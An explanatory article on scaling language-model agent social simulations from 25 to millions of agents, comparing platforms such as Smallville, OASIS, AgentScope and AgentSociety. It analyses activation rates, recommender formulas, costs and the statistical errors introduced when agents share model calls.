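# Scaling language-model agent simulations from dozens to millions of agents

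## What is being scaled, and how did simulations grow from 25 agents to a million?

A language-model agent simulation is a simulated society in which a large language model plays every member. For each member in turn, the program gives the model a short description of the person and what they can currently see, and asks what they do next. It then updates the simulated world with the answer. Researchers use these simulations to study how rumours spread, how opinions harden and how crowds form. The best-known early example, from 2023, had 25 members. Since then, other teams have announced populations of a thousand, ten thousand, a million and, in one case, a billion.

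Small populations already show some collective behaviour. Agents herd, following the earlier choices of others instead of their own judgement. They polarize, either shifting as a group to a more extreme position or splitting into opposed camps. They also tend towards homogeneity, varying less than a human group would, often because one model plays all of them. Much of the close observation comes from populations of 25 to 1,000 agents. It is unsettled whether the findings carry over to far larger populations, and the reported sizes are harder to compare than they appear.

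### The older method and the new part

Agent-based modelling is decades older than language models. An agent-based model lets collective outcomes arise from the actions of many individual agents, each of which traditionally follows fixed rules. Researchers have used such models to evaluate vaccination protocols during the COVID-19 pandemic, to predict housing-market crashes and to design evacuation programmes for war refugees. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, write the core of the method as one update rule:

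$$s_i(t+1) = f\big(s_i(t),\ \textstyle\bigcup_j m_{ij}(t),\ e(t),\ \theta\big)$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the state of agent $i$ at time $t$ (its age, its sex, whether it is infected), $m_{ij}$ is whatever reaches it from neighbour $j$ (in an epidemic, the infection), $e$ is the environment, and $\theta$ holds fixed parameters such as the infectivity of a virus. The environment has its own update rule. A run applies both rules repeatedly, and the researcher mostly looks at totals, such as new infections per day.

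The weak spot is $f$, which someone has to write in advance. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSociety* that opinion models often turn a person's view into a number and a conversation into an equation, although people talk in words. Chopra and colleagues address this by adding an input to $f$, $\ell(\cdot \mid s_i, e, \theta)$, which is the output of a language model given a description of the agent and its surroundings. They leave the neighbours, messages, environment and loop unchanged.

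The function $\ell$ has no index $i$ because every agent uses the same model. Unless the researcher mixes several models, agents can differ only through the text of their prompts or the randomness with which the model picks its words.

A language model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary code. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the program that builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of state. In a social simulation, the harness supplies a persona (text describing the agent's age, job, interests and views), usually some memory of what has happened to the agent, and a loop of perceiving and acting. One pass through the loop is called an activation.

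### Twenty-five agents in a small town

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) combined these parts in Smallville, a town in the style of the video game The Sims. Each of its 25 inhabitants began as one paragraph of text. John Lin, for instance, runs a pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and knows of two neighbours he has never met.

The harness split that paragraph into phrases and stored them as the agent's first memories. It then logged, in plain English, whatever the agent did or perceived. The whole log was too long for a prompt, so before each decision the harness scored every memory on recency, importance and relevance. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the memory was last retrieved. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gave the memory when it was stored. Relevance measured how similar the memory's text was to the current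 situation. The harness rescaled the three scores, added them with equal weight and put as many of the top memories into the prompt as would fit. Two or three times a day, it also asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent events and stored those as memories. The model also wrote daily plans, which went into the same log.

The researchers then gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party and let the town run for two game days. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party when asked, and the researchers traced each report to a conversation in the log. Five of the twelve guests turned up. The number of agents who knew about another agent's run for mayor rose from one to eight.

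The same run showed early signs of agents becoming alike, a concern in later studies. The agents were too agreeable, possibly because of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even when it didn't suit her persona, and her stated interests drifted towards those of the other agents over time. The run took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

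### More agents, less of each

In 2024 alone, different teams published simulations with about a thousand, a hundred thousand and a million agents, and the larger ones did not always come after the smaller ones. The simulations differ in how much each agent does.

*Project Sid* (Altera.AL, 2024) stayed closest to Smallville. It placed agents in Minecraft, a video game about mining and building, and each agent ran ten software modules at once. Single societies held 50 to 100 agents, and larger runs spread 500 to 1,000 agents across several interacting societies. The study examined whether agents took up specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. It also described a problem that gets worse when agents interact. For example, one agent's chat module agrees to hand over a pickaxe while its action module sends it exploring, and the agent that asked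 starts mining with a tool it does not have.

Piao and colleagues built a simulated city with an economy, in which more than 10,000 agents commute, work, shop and send messages. *GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a general platform for up to 100,000 agents. Its ready-made scenarios include a job market, a recommender system (software that picks items for users) and a group discussion. One round of the job market at full size took 15,492 seconds (about 4.3 hours) on a server with eight graphics processors.

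*Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ran a million agents on a much smaller task, a game from behavioural economics in which each player names a number between 0 and 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. With a small model and a short prompt, the run took 12 minutes on four machines with eight processors each, or about 0.02 seconds of processor time per agent. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also simulated a million agents, in imitations of X and Reddit where they post, follow, like and comment.

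Two projects went beyond a million agents. Chopra and colleagues simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the pandemic, each choosing whether to isolate at home and whether to work. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated how opinions spread about the claim that AI automation will lead to mass unemployment.

### What the number of agents counts

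A headcount can be misleading because it doesn't show whether the agents interact. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and built a simulation of every one of them. When a researcher asks a question, the harness puts one person's transcript into a prompt and the model answers as that person would. The simulated people fill in surveys, choose moves in economic games and respond to experiments. There are about forty times as many of them as there are agents in Smallville, but they never interact with one another. Piao and colleagues' comparison table of simulators still lists the study in the class of 1,000 to 10,000 agents, next to the Minecraft societies.

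The study is valuable because it measures how well a single agent matches a real person. In the 2026 revision, agents given interview transcripts matched their person's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 69.4% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the agents did about 87% as well as the people themselves. (The first version reported 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and other later work quote.) Agents given only demographic details matched 60.4% of the time, 1.1 points above the 59.3% achieved by giving everybody the sample's most common answer. That small difference is a concern for simulations with a million agents, because nobody has a million two-hour interviews and the very large platforms rely on personas much closer to the demographic kind.

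The table shows what agents in each simulation receive from one another, the only part of the design that can produce herding or polarization.

| Simulation | Headline size | What reaches an agent from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Smallville | 25 | Face-to-face conversation, and the sight of what others are doing |
| *Project Sid* | 500–1,000, in several societies | Speech and actions in a shared game world |
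| Park and colleagues, interviews | 1,052 | Nothing |
| Piao and colleagues | Over 10,000 | About nine messages a day |
| Tang and colleagues | 100,000 | Depends on the scenario |
| Pan and colleagues | 1 million | Nothing in a single round; in repeated games, the last winning number |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 million | Posts, comments and likes that a recommender selects |
| Chopra and colleagues | 8.4 million | Infection through contacts, and local case numbers |
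| Guan and colleagues | 1 billion | The opinion and profile of a better-connected agent |

Reported interaction counts can include more than exchanges between agents. Piao and colleagues report five million interactions in their simulated city, or about 492 per agent per day. About 466 of those 492 are requests for information about the urban environment, and under 2% are messages to other agents.

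Other simulations reach large populations without querying the model separately for each agent. Chopra and colleagues query the model once for each type of person and let everyone of that type draw from the resulting probabilities. Guan and colleagues draw their billion agents from 10,000 survey profiles, so an average of 100,000 agents share each persona. A small network replaces the language model for most of the agents' decisions. GenSim, a smaller platform, has a "script mode" in which a single model call writes a whole dialogue between two agents, such as a doctor and a teacher.

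Some agents seldom act. In OASIS, each agent has 24 probabilities of being activated, one for each hour of the day. If the average probability were 1%, about 10,000 agents in a million-agent simulation would act in a given hour. This resembles real social media, where most account holders are idle at any moment. Population size (N, the number of agents in the simulation) is therefore separate from the number of agents that act, and an effect of "scale" might come from either.

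### Steadier averages are a different matter

Some of the evidence that size matters comes from simulations in which the agents don't interact. Tang and colleagues had a model predict film ratings for samples of 3,200 to 3.2 million user-film pairs, ten times at each size. No simulated user saw another's rating. The results fluctuated far less in the larger samples, and they conclude that small simulations can be unreliable. But random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the average of a sample a thousand times larger should fluctuate about 32 times less, whatever the agents are like.

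The same is true of part of what Guan and colleagues call scaling laws. In their trust game, one player decides how much money to send to a stranger, who decides how much to give back. Each agent decided once how much to send and, separately, how much it would return for each of ten possible amounts, so no agent's choice affected any other agent. The estimates became more precise as the population grew, as they would in a larger opinion poll. Guan and colleagues also report that the gap between young and old senders became more pronounced as the population grew. Independent answers give no reason to expect that, and it seems more likely that the estimates from small samples were noisy and moved closer to the true gap as the samples grew.

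### Three senses in which a result can hold

If a study of 100 agents finds herding, the claim that this finding holds for a million agents can mean three things. It may be only about direction, meaning that agents in the larger population still follow earlier choices rather than resist them. It may be about strength, meaning that an early "like" raises the number of later ones by roughly the same proportion. An effect can keep its direction while its strength shrinks to nothing as the population grows. Physicists use the term "finite-size effect" for behaviour that appears only because a system is small and fades as it grows. Finally, the claim may be about mechanism, meaning that the same cause produces herding at both sizes. The natural test is to remove the suspected cause from both populations and see whether the herding disappears in both.

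The party in Smallville shows how the direction, strength and mechanism of an effect can change separately with scale. In a town of 25,000, word would still spread over the same two days, so the direction holds. But an agent can have only so many conversations in that time, and if twelve others heard of the party again, the informed share would fall from 52% to 0.05%. The effect would be just as strong measured by the number of agents informed, but far weaker measured by their share of the population. If the town also had a social network with a recommender, Isabella might reach half the population with one post, which would restore roughly the original share without any gossip.

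The mechanism behind a group's behavior is especially hard to identify with language models because agents can agree without influencing each other. In a single round of the number game, before agents had learned anything about each other, those on most of the models that Pan and colleagues tried gave answers around 50. Adding an instruction to think step by step moved the winning number for one model from 33.70 to 12.76. Someone who saw only the final numbers might mistake the similar answers for a crowd converging, when they came from one model answering the same question many times.

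If all three senses hold from a thousand agents upwards, a million-agent run gives social scientists little more than smoother averages, and a smaller, cheaper study is good enough. If they don't hold, some published small-scale results are artefacts of their size. Yang and colleagues ran experiments with populations from hundreds to tens of thousands of agents, and found stronger group dynamics and more diverse and helpful opinions in the larger ones. They also note that earlier work on this kind of simulation had left the importance of scale largely unexplored.

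These simulations also interest people who want to know how large numbers of copies of one AI system would behave together. *Project Sid* has this focus. Its stated aim is AI agents that can live alongside people and each other, and it uses human society mainly as a benchmark. The missing index on $\ell$ is a source of error for a sociologist modelling voters, but it accurately describes ten thousand copies of the same assistant. However, a deployed assistant has tasks and tools, and isn't instructed to play a character such as the pharmacist John Lin. We can therefore learn little about such assistants from a result in a simulated town unless the mechanism behind it also operates among them, though the effect's direction and strength may differ.

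## How does a platform run a million agents?

OASIS, Yang and colleagues' simulation of X and Reddit, is a useful example because its agents can influence one another and its code is public. It has five parts: a database that holds the state of the simulated site, a recommender, the agents, a clock that sets when each agent acts, and a system that spreads the model calls over many graphics processors. At any moment, most of the million agents are only rows in the database, because the language model runs for an agent only when the clock activates it.

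### One time step

A time step stands for three simulated minutes. At every step, the program makes a random draw for each agent, using its activation probability for the current hour. For agents modelled on real accounts, the figure comes from the account's history:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\max_k f_{kj}}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is how often user $i$ was active in hour $j$, and the divisor is the same count for the busiest user in that hour. The busiest user in each hour therefore has probability 1, even at four in the morning. The formula keeps the differences between users but loses much of the difference between busy and quiet hours. The probabilities still matter. When Yang and colleagues set them all to 1 and replayed 28 stories that had spread on Twitter, the agents acted far too often and the simulation no longer tracked the real spread well.

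The program then builds a prompt for each activated agent. It contains the agent's persona, a few posts with their likes and comments, the agent's earlier actions with the reasons it gave for them, and a menu of actions. The full menu has 21 actions. Agents can sign up, post, repost, comment, follow, mute, search for posts or users, look at trending topics and refresh their feed. They can like or dislike posts and comments, and reverse most of these choices. They can also do nothing, and the prompt includes the explanation that most of the time a user just doesn't feel like reposting or liking anything, so its wording partly determines how passive the agents are.

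The model answers in a fixed format, with a reason and one or more actions. Agents send their requests without waiting for each other, so thousands of requests can be in progress at once, and a manager program divides them evenly among the processors. When an answer arrives, the program carries out the actions in the database by adding a post, raising a like count or recording a new follower. Agents that act later can see the result.

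Agents activated in the same step mostly can't react to each other, since they all start from roughly the same state of the site. A chain of influence can therefore have at most about as many links as the run has steps, however large the population is.

### What each agent gets to see

No agent can read a million users' posts, so the recommender decides who can influence whom. In the X version, posts come from two sources. The program ranks posts from accounts the agent follows by their number of likes. It ranks posts from the rest of the site by a score:

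$$\text{Score} = R \times F \times S$$

$$R = \ln\!\left(\frac{271.8 - (t_{\text{current}} - t_{\text{created}})}{100}\right), \quad F = \max\big(1,\ \log_{1000}(\text{followers}+1)\big), \quad S = \cos(E_p, E_u)$$

$R$, the recency score, is 1 for a brand-new post and falls to zero at an age of 171.8. The paper doesn't give the unit of time. If it is time steps, a post from the start of a 60-step run still has 75% of its score at the end, but if it is minutes, the score drops below zero just before the end.

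$F$ gives a mild boost to posts from authors with many followers. It stays at 1 up to 999 followers and reaches 2 at a million, so follower count can at most double a post's score. $S$ measures how well the post matches the user. A language model trained on billions of tweets turns the post into a list of numbers, $E_p$, and the user's profile and recent posts into another, $E_u$. $S$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists.

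The Reddit version ignores the reader's interests. It gives each post a "hot score" based on its upvotes $u$, its downvotes $d$ and its submission time $t$ in seconds:

$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,\,1)\big) + \text{sign}(u-d)\cdot\frac{t - t_0}{45000}$$

Among posts with more upvotes than downvotes, having ten times as many net votes raises the score as much as being 12.5 hours newer. But the start date $t_0$ is in December 2005, so the fraction is about 13,000 for a post from August 2024. Such a post scores about 13,000 with one net upvote, about −13,000 with one net downvote, and exactly 0 with equal votes. Having a thousand net upvotes instead of one adds only 3. As printed, the formula therefore lets a post's first vote largely determine whether anyone will see it. This is relevant to OASIS's herding tests, some of which start posts with a single like or dislike.

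In the Twitter replays, the spread of stories depended heavily on the recommender. Without it, some entertainment stories still spread because fans follow each other closely. In most other groups, one popular account broadcast the story to its followers and it spread no further.

### Inventing a million people

Yang and colleagues took 196 real X users with large followings and used a language model to invent the rest of the population. For each invented user, the program draws an age, a gender, one of the 16 personality types from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, one of 13 professions and some interests. The model then writes a name, a short biography and a persona to fit.

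The program draws age, personality and profession independently of each other. This preserves how common each trait is but loses the correlations between traits. If 20% of users are students and 15% are over 60, independent draws would make 3% of the population students over 60, far more than in any real country. The model may make an odd combination sound plausible when it writes the biography, but it can't restore the missing correlations.

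Next, the program connects the users. Each ordinary user draws two topics of interest from a list of nine. If a topic matches that of a core user, the ordinary user follows that core user with a fixed probability, which the paper gives as 0.2 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. If each core user had one of nine equally popular topics, a probability of 0.1 would mean that an ordinary user follows about four core users and each core user starts with about 21,000 followers. Both numbers would double at 0.2, to about eight and 42,000.

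The paper's rule seems to produce a network in which 196 accounts have tens of thousands of followers each and a million accounts have none. That would be simpler than the scale-free network the paper describes, in which the number of connections varies enormously and has no typical value. Ordinary users do not follow each other at the start, though they can do so during the run. Until then, an ordinary user's post can reach other people only if the recommender picks it.

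### The million-agent run

Yang and colleagues used this population to study misinformation. They took four news stories, on health, technology, entertainment and education, and wrote a false counterpart to each. In the technology pair, the true story was that Amazon is expanding drone delivery in some cities, and the false one was that Amazon will get rid of all its delivery drivers within two years. The same core user posted both versions of every story.

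The simulation ran for 60 steps, or three simulated hours. In every step, core users acted with probability 0.1 and ordinary users with probability 0.01, so the run didn't use the daily rhythms that the clock allows. Agents could take 8 of the 21 actions, and the 8 listed don't include "do nothing". All agents used Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The run took up to a week on 24 Nvidia A100s, graphics processors common in data centres, and produced 733,824 posts.

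The researchers matched posts to stories by word overlap, giving rare words more weight, and counted a post as relevant if its similarity was above 0.2. On all four topics, posts related to the false version consistently outnumbered posts related to the true one. Both counts rose quickly and then fell as other subjects took over, but the false stories stayed more active. The researchers conclude that misinformation has more influence than official news.

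The evidence for this is thin because there are only four pairs of stories, and the stories in each pair differ in more than truth. Every false story is more dramatic than its true counterpart and ends in at least one hashtag, such as #EducationCrisis, while the true stories have none. Agents may have responded to the livelier text, or copied the hashtags, which would raise the word overlap. One of the stories labeled true reports record ticket sales for *Avengers: Forever*, but no film of that name had come out when the paper appeared.

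The measure also can't distinguish belief from disbelief, because a post that mocks the claim about Amazon's drivers shares as many words with it as a post that repeats it. The researchers didn't compare the results with how people respond to the same stories. They also didn't run the experiment with a smaller population, so it can't show whether a million agents behave differently from a thousand.

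### How many of the million take part?

Yang and colleagues advertise "up to one million agents interacting simultaneously" on their project page. In the misinformation run, about 10,000 ordinary users and 20 core users acted in an average step. With about a 1% chance of acting in each step, an ordinary agent would act 0.6 times on average over 60 steps. The chance that it never acted is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%.

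| Number of activations in 60 steps | Share of ordinary agents | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 547,000 |
| One | 33.2% | 332,000 |
| Two or more | 12.1% | 121,000 |

Real sites also have many idle accounts, but many of the people behind them read without posting, and what they read can change their minds. An agent reads only when the program activates it, so more than half of the million agents never saw any post. They affected the others only by adding to the core users' follower counts, which slightly raise those users' scores in the recommender.

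Low activation also leaves agents with little history. About 453,000 ordinary agents took about 600,000 actions in total, so roughly three quarters of the actions were an agent's first. In one of OASIS's smaller tests on Reddit, 10,000 agents each acted with probability 0.1 at each of 30 steps, and by the same calculation only about a third of the actions were first ones. If opinions harden because agents keep returning to a discussion, this effect would have had less chance to appear in the larger population because of the activation rate and the length of the run, not the number of agents.

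The run also produced about 1.2 posts for every activation, perhaps because one answer can contain several actions and a repost may count as a post. If each prompt showed five posts, as in the same Reddit test, the average post would have had about four readers. The recommender probably showed a few posts to many agents and most posts to none.

Wu and Xiao (2026) argue in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* that the effect of a social influence depends on how often it reaches an agent making a decision. In one of their rule-based simulations, an agent whose partner has cheated it tells four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions made by agents who had heard relevant gossip fell from 0.75 to 0.013, and the gossip lost almost all its effect. When they replaced the gossip with a public record, the share stayed near 0.93. A recommender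 can resemble the public record if it shows everyone the same few posts, or gossip if it gives each reader a different selection.

The billion-agent network of Guan and colleagues also has few agents active at a time. The best-connected 20% are "influencers", and 1% of the influencers act in each round. That is two million agents, or 0.2% of the population, although the agents connected to them may change their own opinions in response.

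The million-agent run amounted to about 600,000 activations of one small model, spread over 453,000 personas and three simulated hours. A population of 10,000 in which everyone acted in every step would have needed the same number of activations, but it would have produced a very different society, with long memories and many repeated encounters.

### What it costs

Yang and colleagues timed one of their Reddit experiments at three sizes, using four A100 GPUs for each. Each agent had a 0.1 probability of acting at each step. The expected number of activations and the processor time per activation can be calculated from their figures.

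| Agents | Expected activations per step | New comments per step | Minutes per step | Processor-seconds per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 129 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,393 | 15 | 3.6 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 made a step only 2.5 times longer, presumably because the processors had been underused. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 made it 18 times longer. A model call shouldn't take longer because the population is larger, so something else must have grown faster than the number of calls. The recommender is a likely cause. The experiment raised the number of posts along with the number of agents, and the program kept a list of top posts for every agent. Each list held 50 posts with 100 agents, 500 with 1,000 and 5,000 with 10,000, so the lists grew from 5,000 entries in total to 50 million.

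The million-agent run fits this pattern. If it took a full week on 24 processors, it used 24 processor-seconds per activation, nearly seven times the figure for 10,000 agents. The two setups differ, and the run may have taken less than a week, but idle agents clearly still take computation if the program has to maintain recommendations for them. By the end of the run, scoring every post for every user would have involved more than 700 billion pairs. Yang and colleagues list both the database and the model calls among the things to speed up.

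The calls are fairly cheap. In a test described in OASIS's software repository, which Yang and colleagues maintain, 100 agents acted once each and used 335,600 input tokens and 16,750 output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 3,400 input and 170 output tokens per activation. By the repository's estimate, a step with 10,000 agents and an activation probability of 0.1 costs ¥2.68 with qwen-plus, a commercial model from Alibaba, and ¥77.17 with the stronger qwen-max, at December 2024 prices. At those rates, the activations in the million-agent run would have cost about ¥1,600 or ¥46,000. The bill would have been a hundred times higher if every agent had acted in every step, so the choice of a 1% activation rate seems more understandable.

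### Other engines, other bottlenecks

AgentScope, the platform on which Pan and colleagues ran their number-guessing game, runs each agent as soon as it has the messages it needs, rather than on a clock. Agents that don't depend on each other run in parallel. When the main program needs an answer that isn't ready, it receives a placeholder and continues. To measure how long this coordination takes, the researchers replaced the model with a stand-in that waited one second and returned a random number. A million agents finished in 40 seconds, whereas running them one after another would take about 12 days. With a real model, then, nearly all the time is spent on the model itself. The game with a million agents took 12 minutes, but it took 85 minutes when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and about 10.6 hours when the researchers also switched to a model roughly nine times larger.

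The method suits the game because no player needs information from another during a round. If each agent reacted to the one before it, far less of the simulation could run in parallel.

AgentSociety, a simulated city built by Piao and colleagues, lets agents act independently and in no fixed order. Giving each agent its own process would exhaust the network connections, since a server has at most 65,535 ports, so the engine runs many agents in each process and lets them share connections. Agents exchange messages over MQTT, a protocol designed for household and industrial devices. In a test with 100,000 simulated senders, it delivered about 44,700 messages a second, more than twice what the researchers estimated they would need.

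The simulated city could also hold far more agents than the experiments used. With a million agents moving around, one step of the environment took 0.17 seconds. The bottleneck was the language model, which the researchers accessed through the commercial service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, between five and seven in the morning to avoid busy hours. With 10,000 agents, a round took 5,681 seconds when split among 8 processes and 459 seconds with 32. Part of this twelvefold speedup seems to have come from the service rather than the engine, because the average model call took 52.5 seconds in the 8-process test and 8 seconds in the 32-process test.

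| Engine | Agents | Model calls in the timed run | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Yang and colleagues) | 1 million | About 600,000, over 60 steps | Up to a week | 24 A100s |
| AgentScope (Pan and colleagues) | 1 million | 2 million, in one round | 12 minutes to 10.6 hours | 32 A100s |
| AgentSociety (Piao and colleagues) | 10,000 | About 54,000 | 8 to 95 minutes a round | 64 processor cores and a commercial model service |

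AgentScope made more than three times as many calls as OASIS in a small fraction of the time because its agents had almost nothing to read. Each agent needed only two calls, one to choose a number and one to extract it from the answer. A platform's speed therefore depends heavily on how much social interaction it has to simulate.

### Since 2024

Later versions of OASIS have added features, but the stated maximum is still a million agents. According to the repository of Yang and colleagues, agents can now take 23 actions. Updates in 2025 introduced group chats, a way to report posts and a way for researchers to interview agents during a run. Since May 2025, agents in the same simulation have also been able to use different models. AgentSociety hasn't grown much either. The journal version by Piao and colleagues, published online in July 2026, still reports just over 10,000 agents.

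Some newer platforms are built for breadth or ease of use. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which language models also help design the experiments and write up the results. Its simulation engine, YuLan-OneSim, has run 50 scenarios from eight areas of social science.

In conventional agent-based models, adding an agent takes little computation. *TeraAgent* (2025) presents an engine for simulating half a trillion agents, where the main difficulties are memory and communication between machines. With language models, the obvious way to approach that scale is to call the model less often. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulation with more than 200,000 agents, builds this option into the platform. The program offers each agent a short list of valid actions, and the researcher decides what picks from the list: fixed rules, a large "teacher" model, or a small "student"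 model trained to copy the teacher.

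## What is lost when many agents share one model call?

A simulator can skip most of its model calls by letting similar agents share an answer. For example, two nurses of the same age, living in the same district and facing the same news, would send the model nearly the same prompt, so one call could serve both. But shared answers can also make agents look alike or move together for reasons unrelated to social influence, which is a problem for anyone studying herding.

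### Archetypes

Chopra and colleagues simulated their 8.4 million New Yorkers by sharing each model answer among many agents, using a software framework called AgentTorch. They group agents into archetypes, whose members would all get the same prompt. The prompt gives the person's gender, age, location and monthly income, the number of new local cases and how it has changed, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. The model must then say whether the person chooses to isolate at home, or to work, answering yes or no with one sentence of explanation. Many residents share each prompt because age and income are given in bands.

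For each archetype $k$ and each action, the program sends the prompt to the model $M$ times and records every answer $\xi_j$ as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The share of yes answers becomes the estimated probability of the action:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\xi_j$$

Every agent in the archetype then makes its own random draw with that probability, so two of them can still act differently. With $K$ archetypes and $A$ actions, a time step takes $K \times A \times M$ calls, regardless of the number of agents.

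With GPT-3.5 and $M = 3$, about 400 calls covered one weekly decision about work for the whole city. That implies around 133 archetypes of 63,000 residents each. The prompts include case numbers from the simulation, so a wave of infections changes the next prompts and the agents can adapt to it.

The researchers tested archetypes against two alternatives, fixed rules for all agents and a separate model call for each agent. They allowed 300 calls per step, which limited the version with separate calls to 300 agents. They tuned each version to past data, then tested its forecasts of infections over the next 16 weeks and unemployment over the next 80.

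| Agents | Population | Mean squared error, unemployment | Mean squared error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One call per agent | 300, scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The fixed rules' typical error in forecasting infections (the square root of these figures) was about 5.5 times as large as the archetypes'. The last row is harder to interpret because each of the 300 agents stood for 28,000 people. If 0.5% of the city were infected, the simulation would contain only one or two sick agents, and the outbreak could die out by chance. The result shows that 300 agents are too few to simulate an epidemic, but not how much accuracy is lost by using archetypes instead of individual calls. Measuring that loss would take a run with 8.4 million separately called agents, which the researchers considered infeasible.

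Simulated work decisions also correlated with official figures on labour force participation in three of the five boroughs. This is encouraging, but a correlation only shows that the two changed in the same direction.

### An error that doesn't shrink with N

Suppose that half of an archetype would isolate if the program called the model for everyone, so $p = 0.5$, and that the program estimates this from $M = 10$ calls. The standard error of the estimate is

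$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

About a third of the time, the estimate will be 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher. Every agent in the archetype then draws from the same wrong probability, so adding agents barely reduces the error.

| Agents in the archetype | Error in the share isolating, ten shared calls | Error with an independent call for each agent |
|---|---|---|
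| 500 | 0.160 | 0.022 |
| 500,000 | 0.158 | 0.0007 |

Half a million agents provide no more information about $p$ than the ten answers they share. The typical error, measured in people, grows from 80 to 79,000.

This error can look like herding. If the program queries the model again each week, two successive estimates will typically differ by about 0.22 even if nothing has changed. Two different answers out of ten could move the share of the archetype isolating from 40% to 60% in a week, and 100,000 people would seem to have changed their minds together. With an independent call for each agent, a move of that size would be overwhelming evidence of a common cause.

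Errors in different archetypes partly cancel out. If $p$ were 0.5 in all 133 New York archetypes, the citywide error from 400 calls would be about 0.025, the same as in a poll of 400 people. That may be good enough for a city total, but the error could be larger in the zip code estimates that Chopra and colleagues also produce, since a few archetypes could make up most of a neighbourhood.

More calls reduce the error, and they are affordable. The researchers tried 1, 3 and 6 calls per archetype, and the results with GPT-3.5 improved considerably as the number rose. A hundred calls would cut the standard error in the example to 0.05, and 133 archetypes would then need 13,300 calls per action, still far fewer than 8.4 million. (Agents with a call each can also err together because they run on the same model, and no number of calls removes that.)

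### Rare behaviour and personal history

With three calls, the estimated probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Suppose 1% of an archetype would ignore a serious outbreak altogether. In 97% of cases, all three answers will be no, and none of the 63,000 people will ignore it. In nearly all the others, one answer will be yes, and 21,000 people will ignore it instead of 630. The average over many runs is correct, but hardly any single run is. This could greatly affect a simulation of rumours or protests if a few unusual people start the cascade.

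Archetypes also have no personal history. The New York prompt doesn't include what the agent did last week, so the weekly draws are independent. If the probability of isolating is 0.5 for four weeks, one agent in 16 isolates throughout, one in 16 never does, and the rest isolate in some weeks but not others. In a real city, half the people might stay at home all month while the other half carry on as usual. The weekly totals would be the same, but the virus would spread through a very different network of contacts.

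Adding each agent's history to the prompt splits every archetype into one for each distinct history. Ten past yes-or-no decisions can turn one archetype into up to 1,024. With a written memory log like the ones in Smallville, every agent would be its own archetype, and no agents could share a model call.

### Prototypes and audits

A less rigid way to share answers is to call the model for some agents and estimate what similar ones would do. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) built such a method, *APS* (Adaptive Prototype Simulation). To measure what it loses, they also ran the full simulation, with a call for every agent in every round, at up to 10 million agents. That took 80 million calls and nearly ten days.

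The agents follow news of a fictional poison gas attack on a subway. In each of eight rounds they choose one of five attitudes to the government's response, from full support to complete distrust. A prompt contains the agent's profile, its previous choice and the previous choices of ten neighbours. The profiles are based on about 90,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, and the larger populations contain altered copies of these profiles.

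One round of APS works as follows:

1. The program calls the model for the agents with the most unusual profiles, which it picked out before the first round.
2. It has sorted the other agents into clusters by profile. In each cluster it chooses some prototypes and calls the model for those.
3. Each remaining agent gets a weighted mix of the answers of its five nearest prototypes. The option with the most weight becomes the agent's attitude, which its neighbours may see in the next round.
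4. The program calls the model for a random sample of these remaining agents, as an audit. It uses the differences between the real and the estimated answers to correct the reported totals, and gives more prototypes to clusters with large errors.

For any one option, the corrected total is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in U}\frac{z_i - h_i}{\psi_i}$$

$h_i$ is the option's weight for agent $i$ after step 3, $U$ is the set of audited agents, $z_i$ is 1 if audited agent $i$ chose the option and 0 if not, and $\psi_i$ is the agent's chance of being audited. If step 3 puts support at 60% and a random audit finds it ten points lower than estimated, the formula lowers the estimate to about 50%. The corrected estimate is right on average, before some final rounding into valid percentages, even if step 3 is badly wrong, though it is noisier in that case. In a test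 with 10,000 agents and the same number of calls, the audit reduced the error from 0.075 to 0.019.

These errors are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning identical. The table compares the final round of APS with the full simulation.

| Agents | Calls, as a share of the full run | Divergence | Agents with the same final attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
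| 3,000 | 37% | 0.011 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10 million | 0.26% | 0.094 | 54% |

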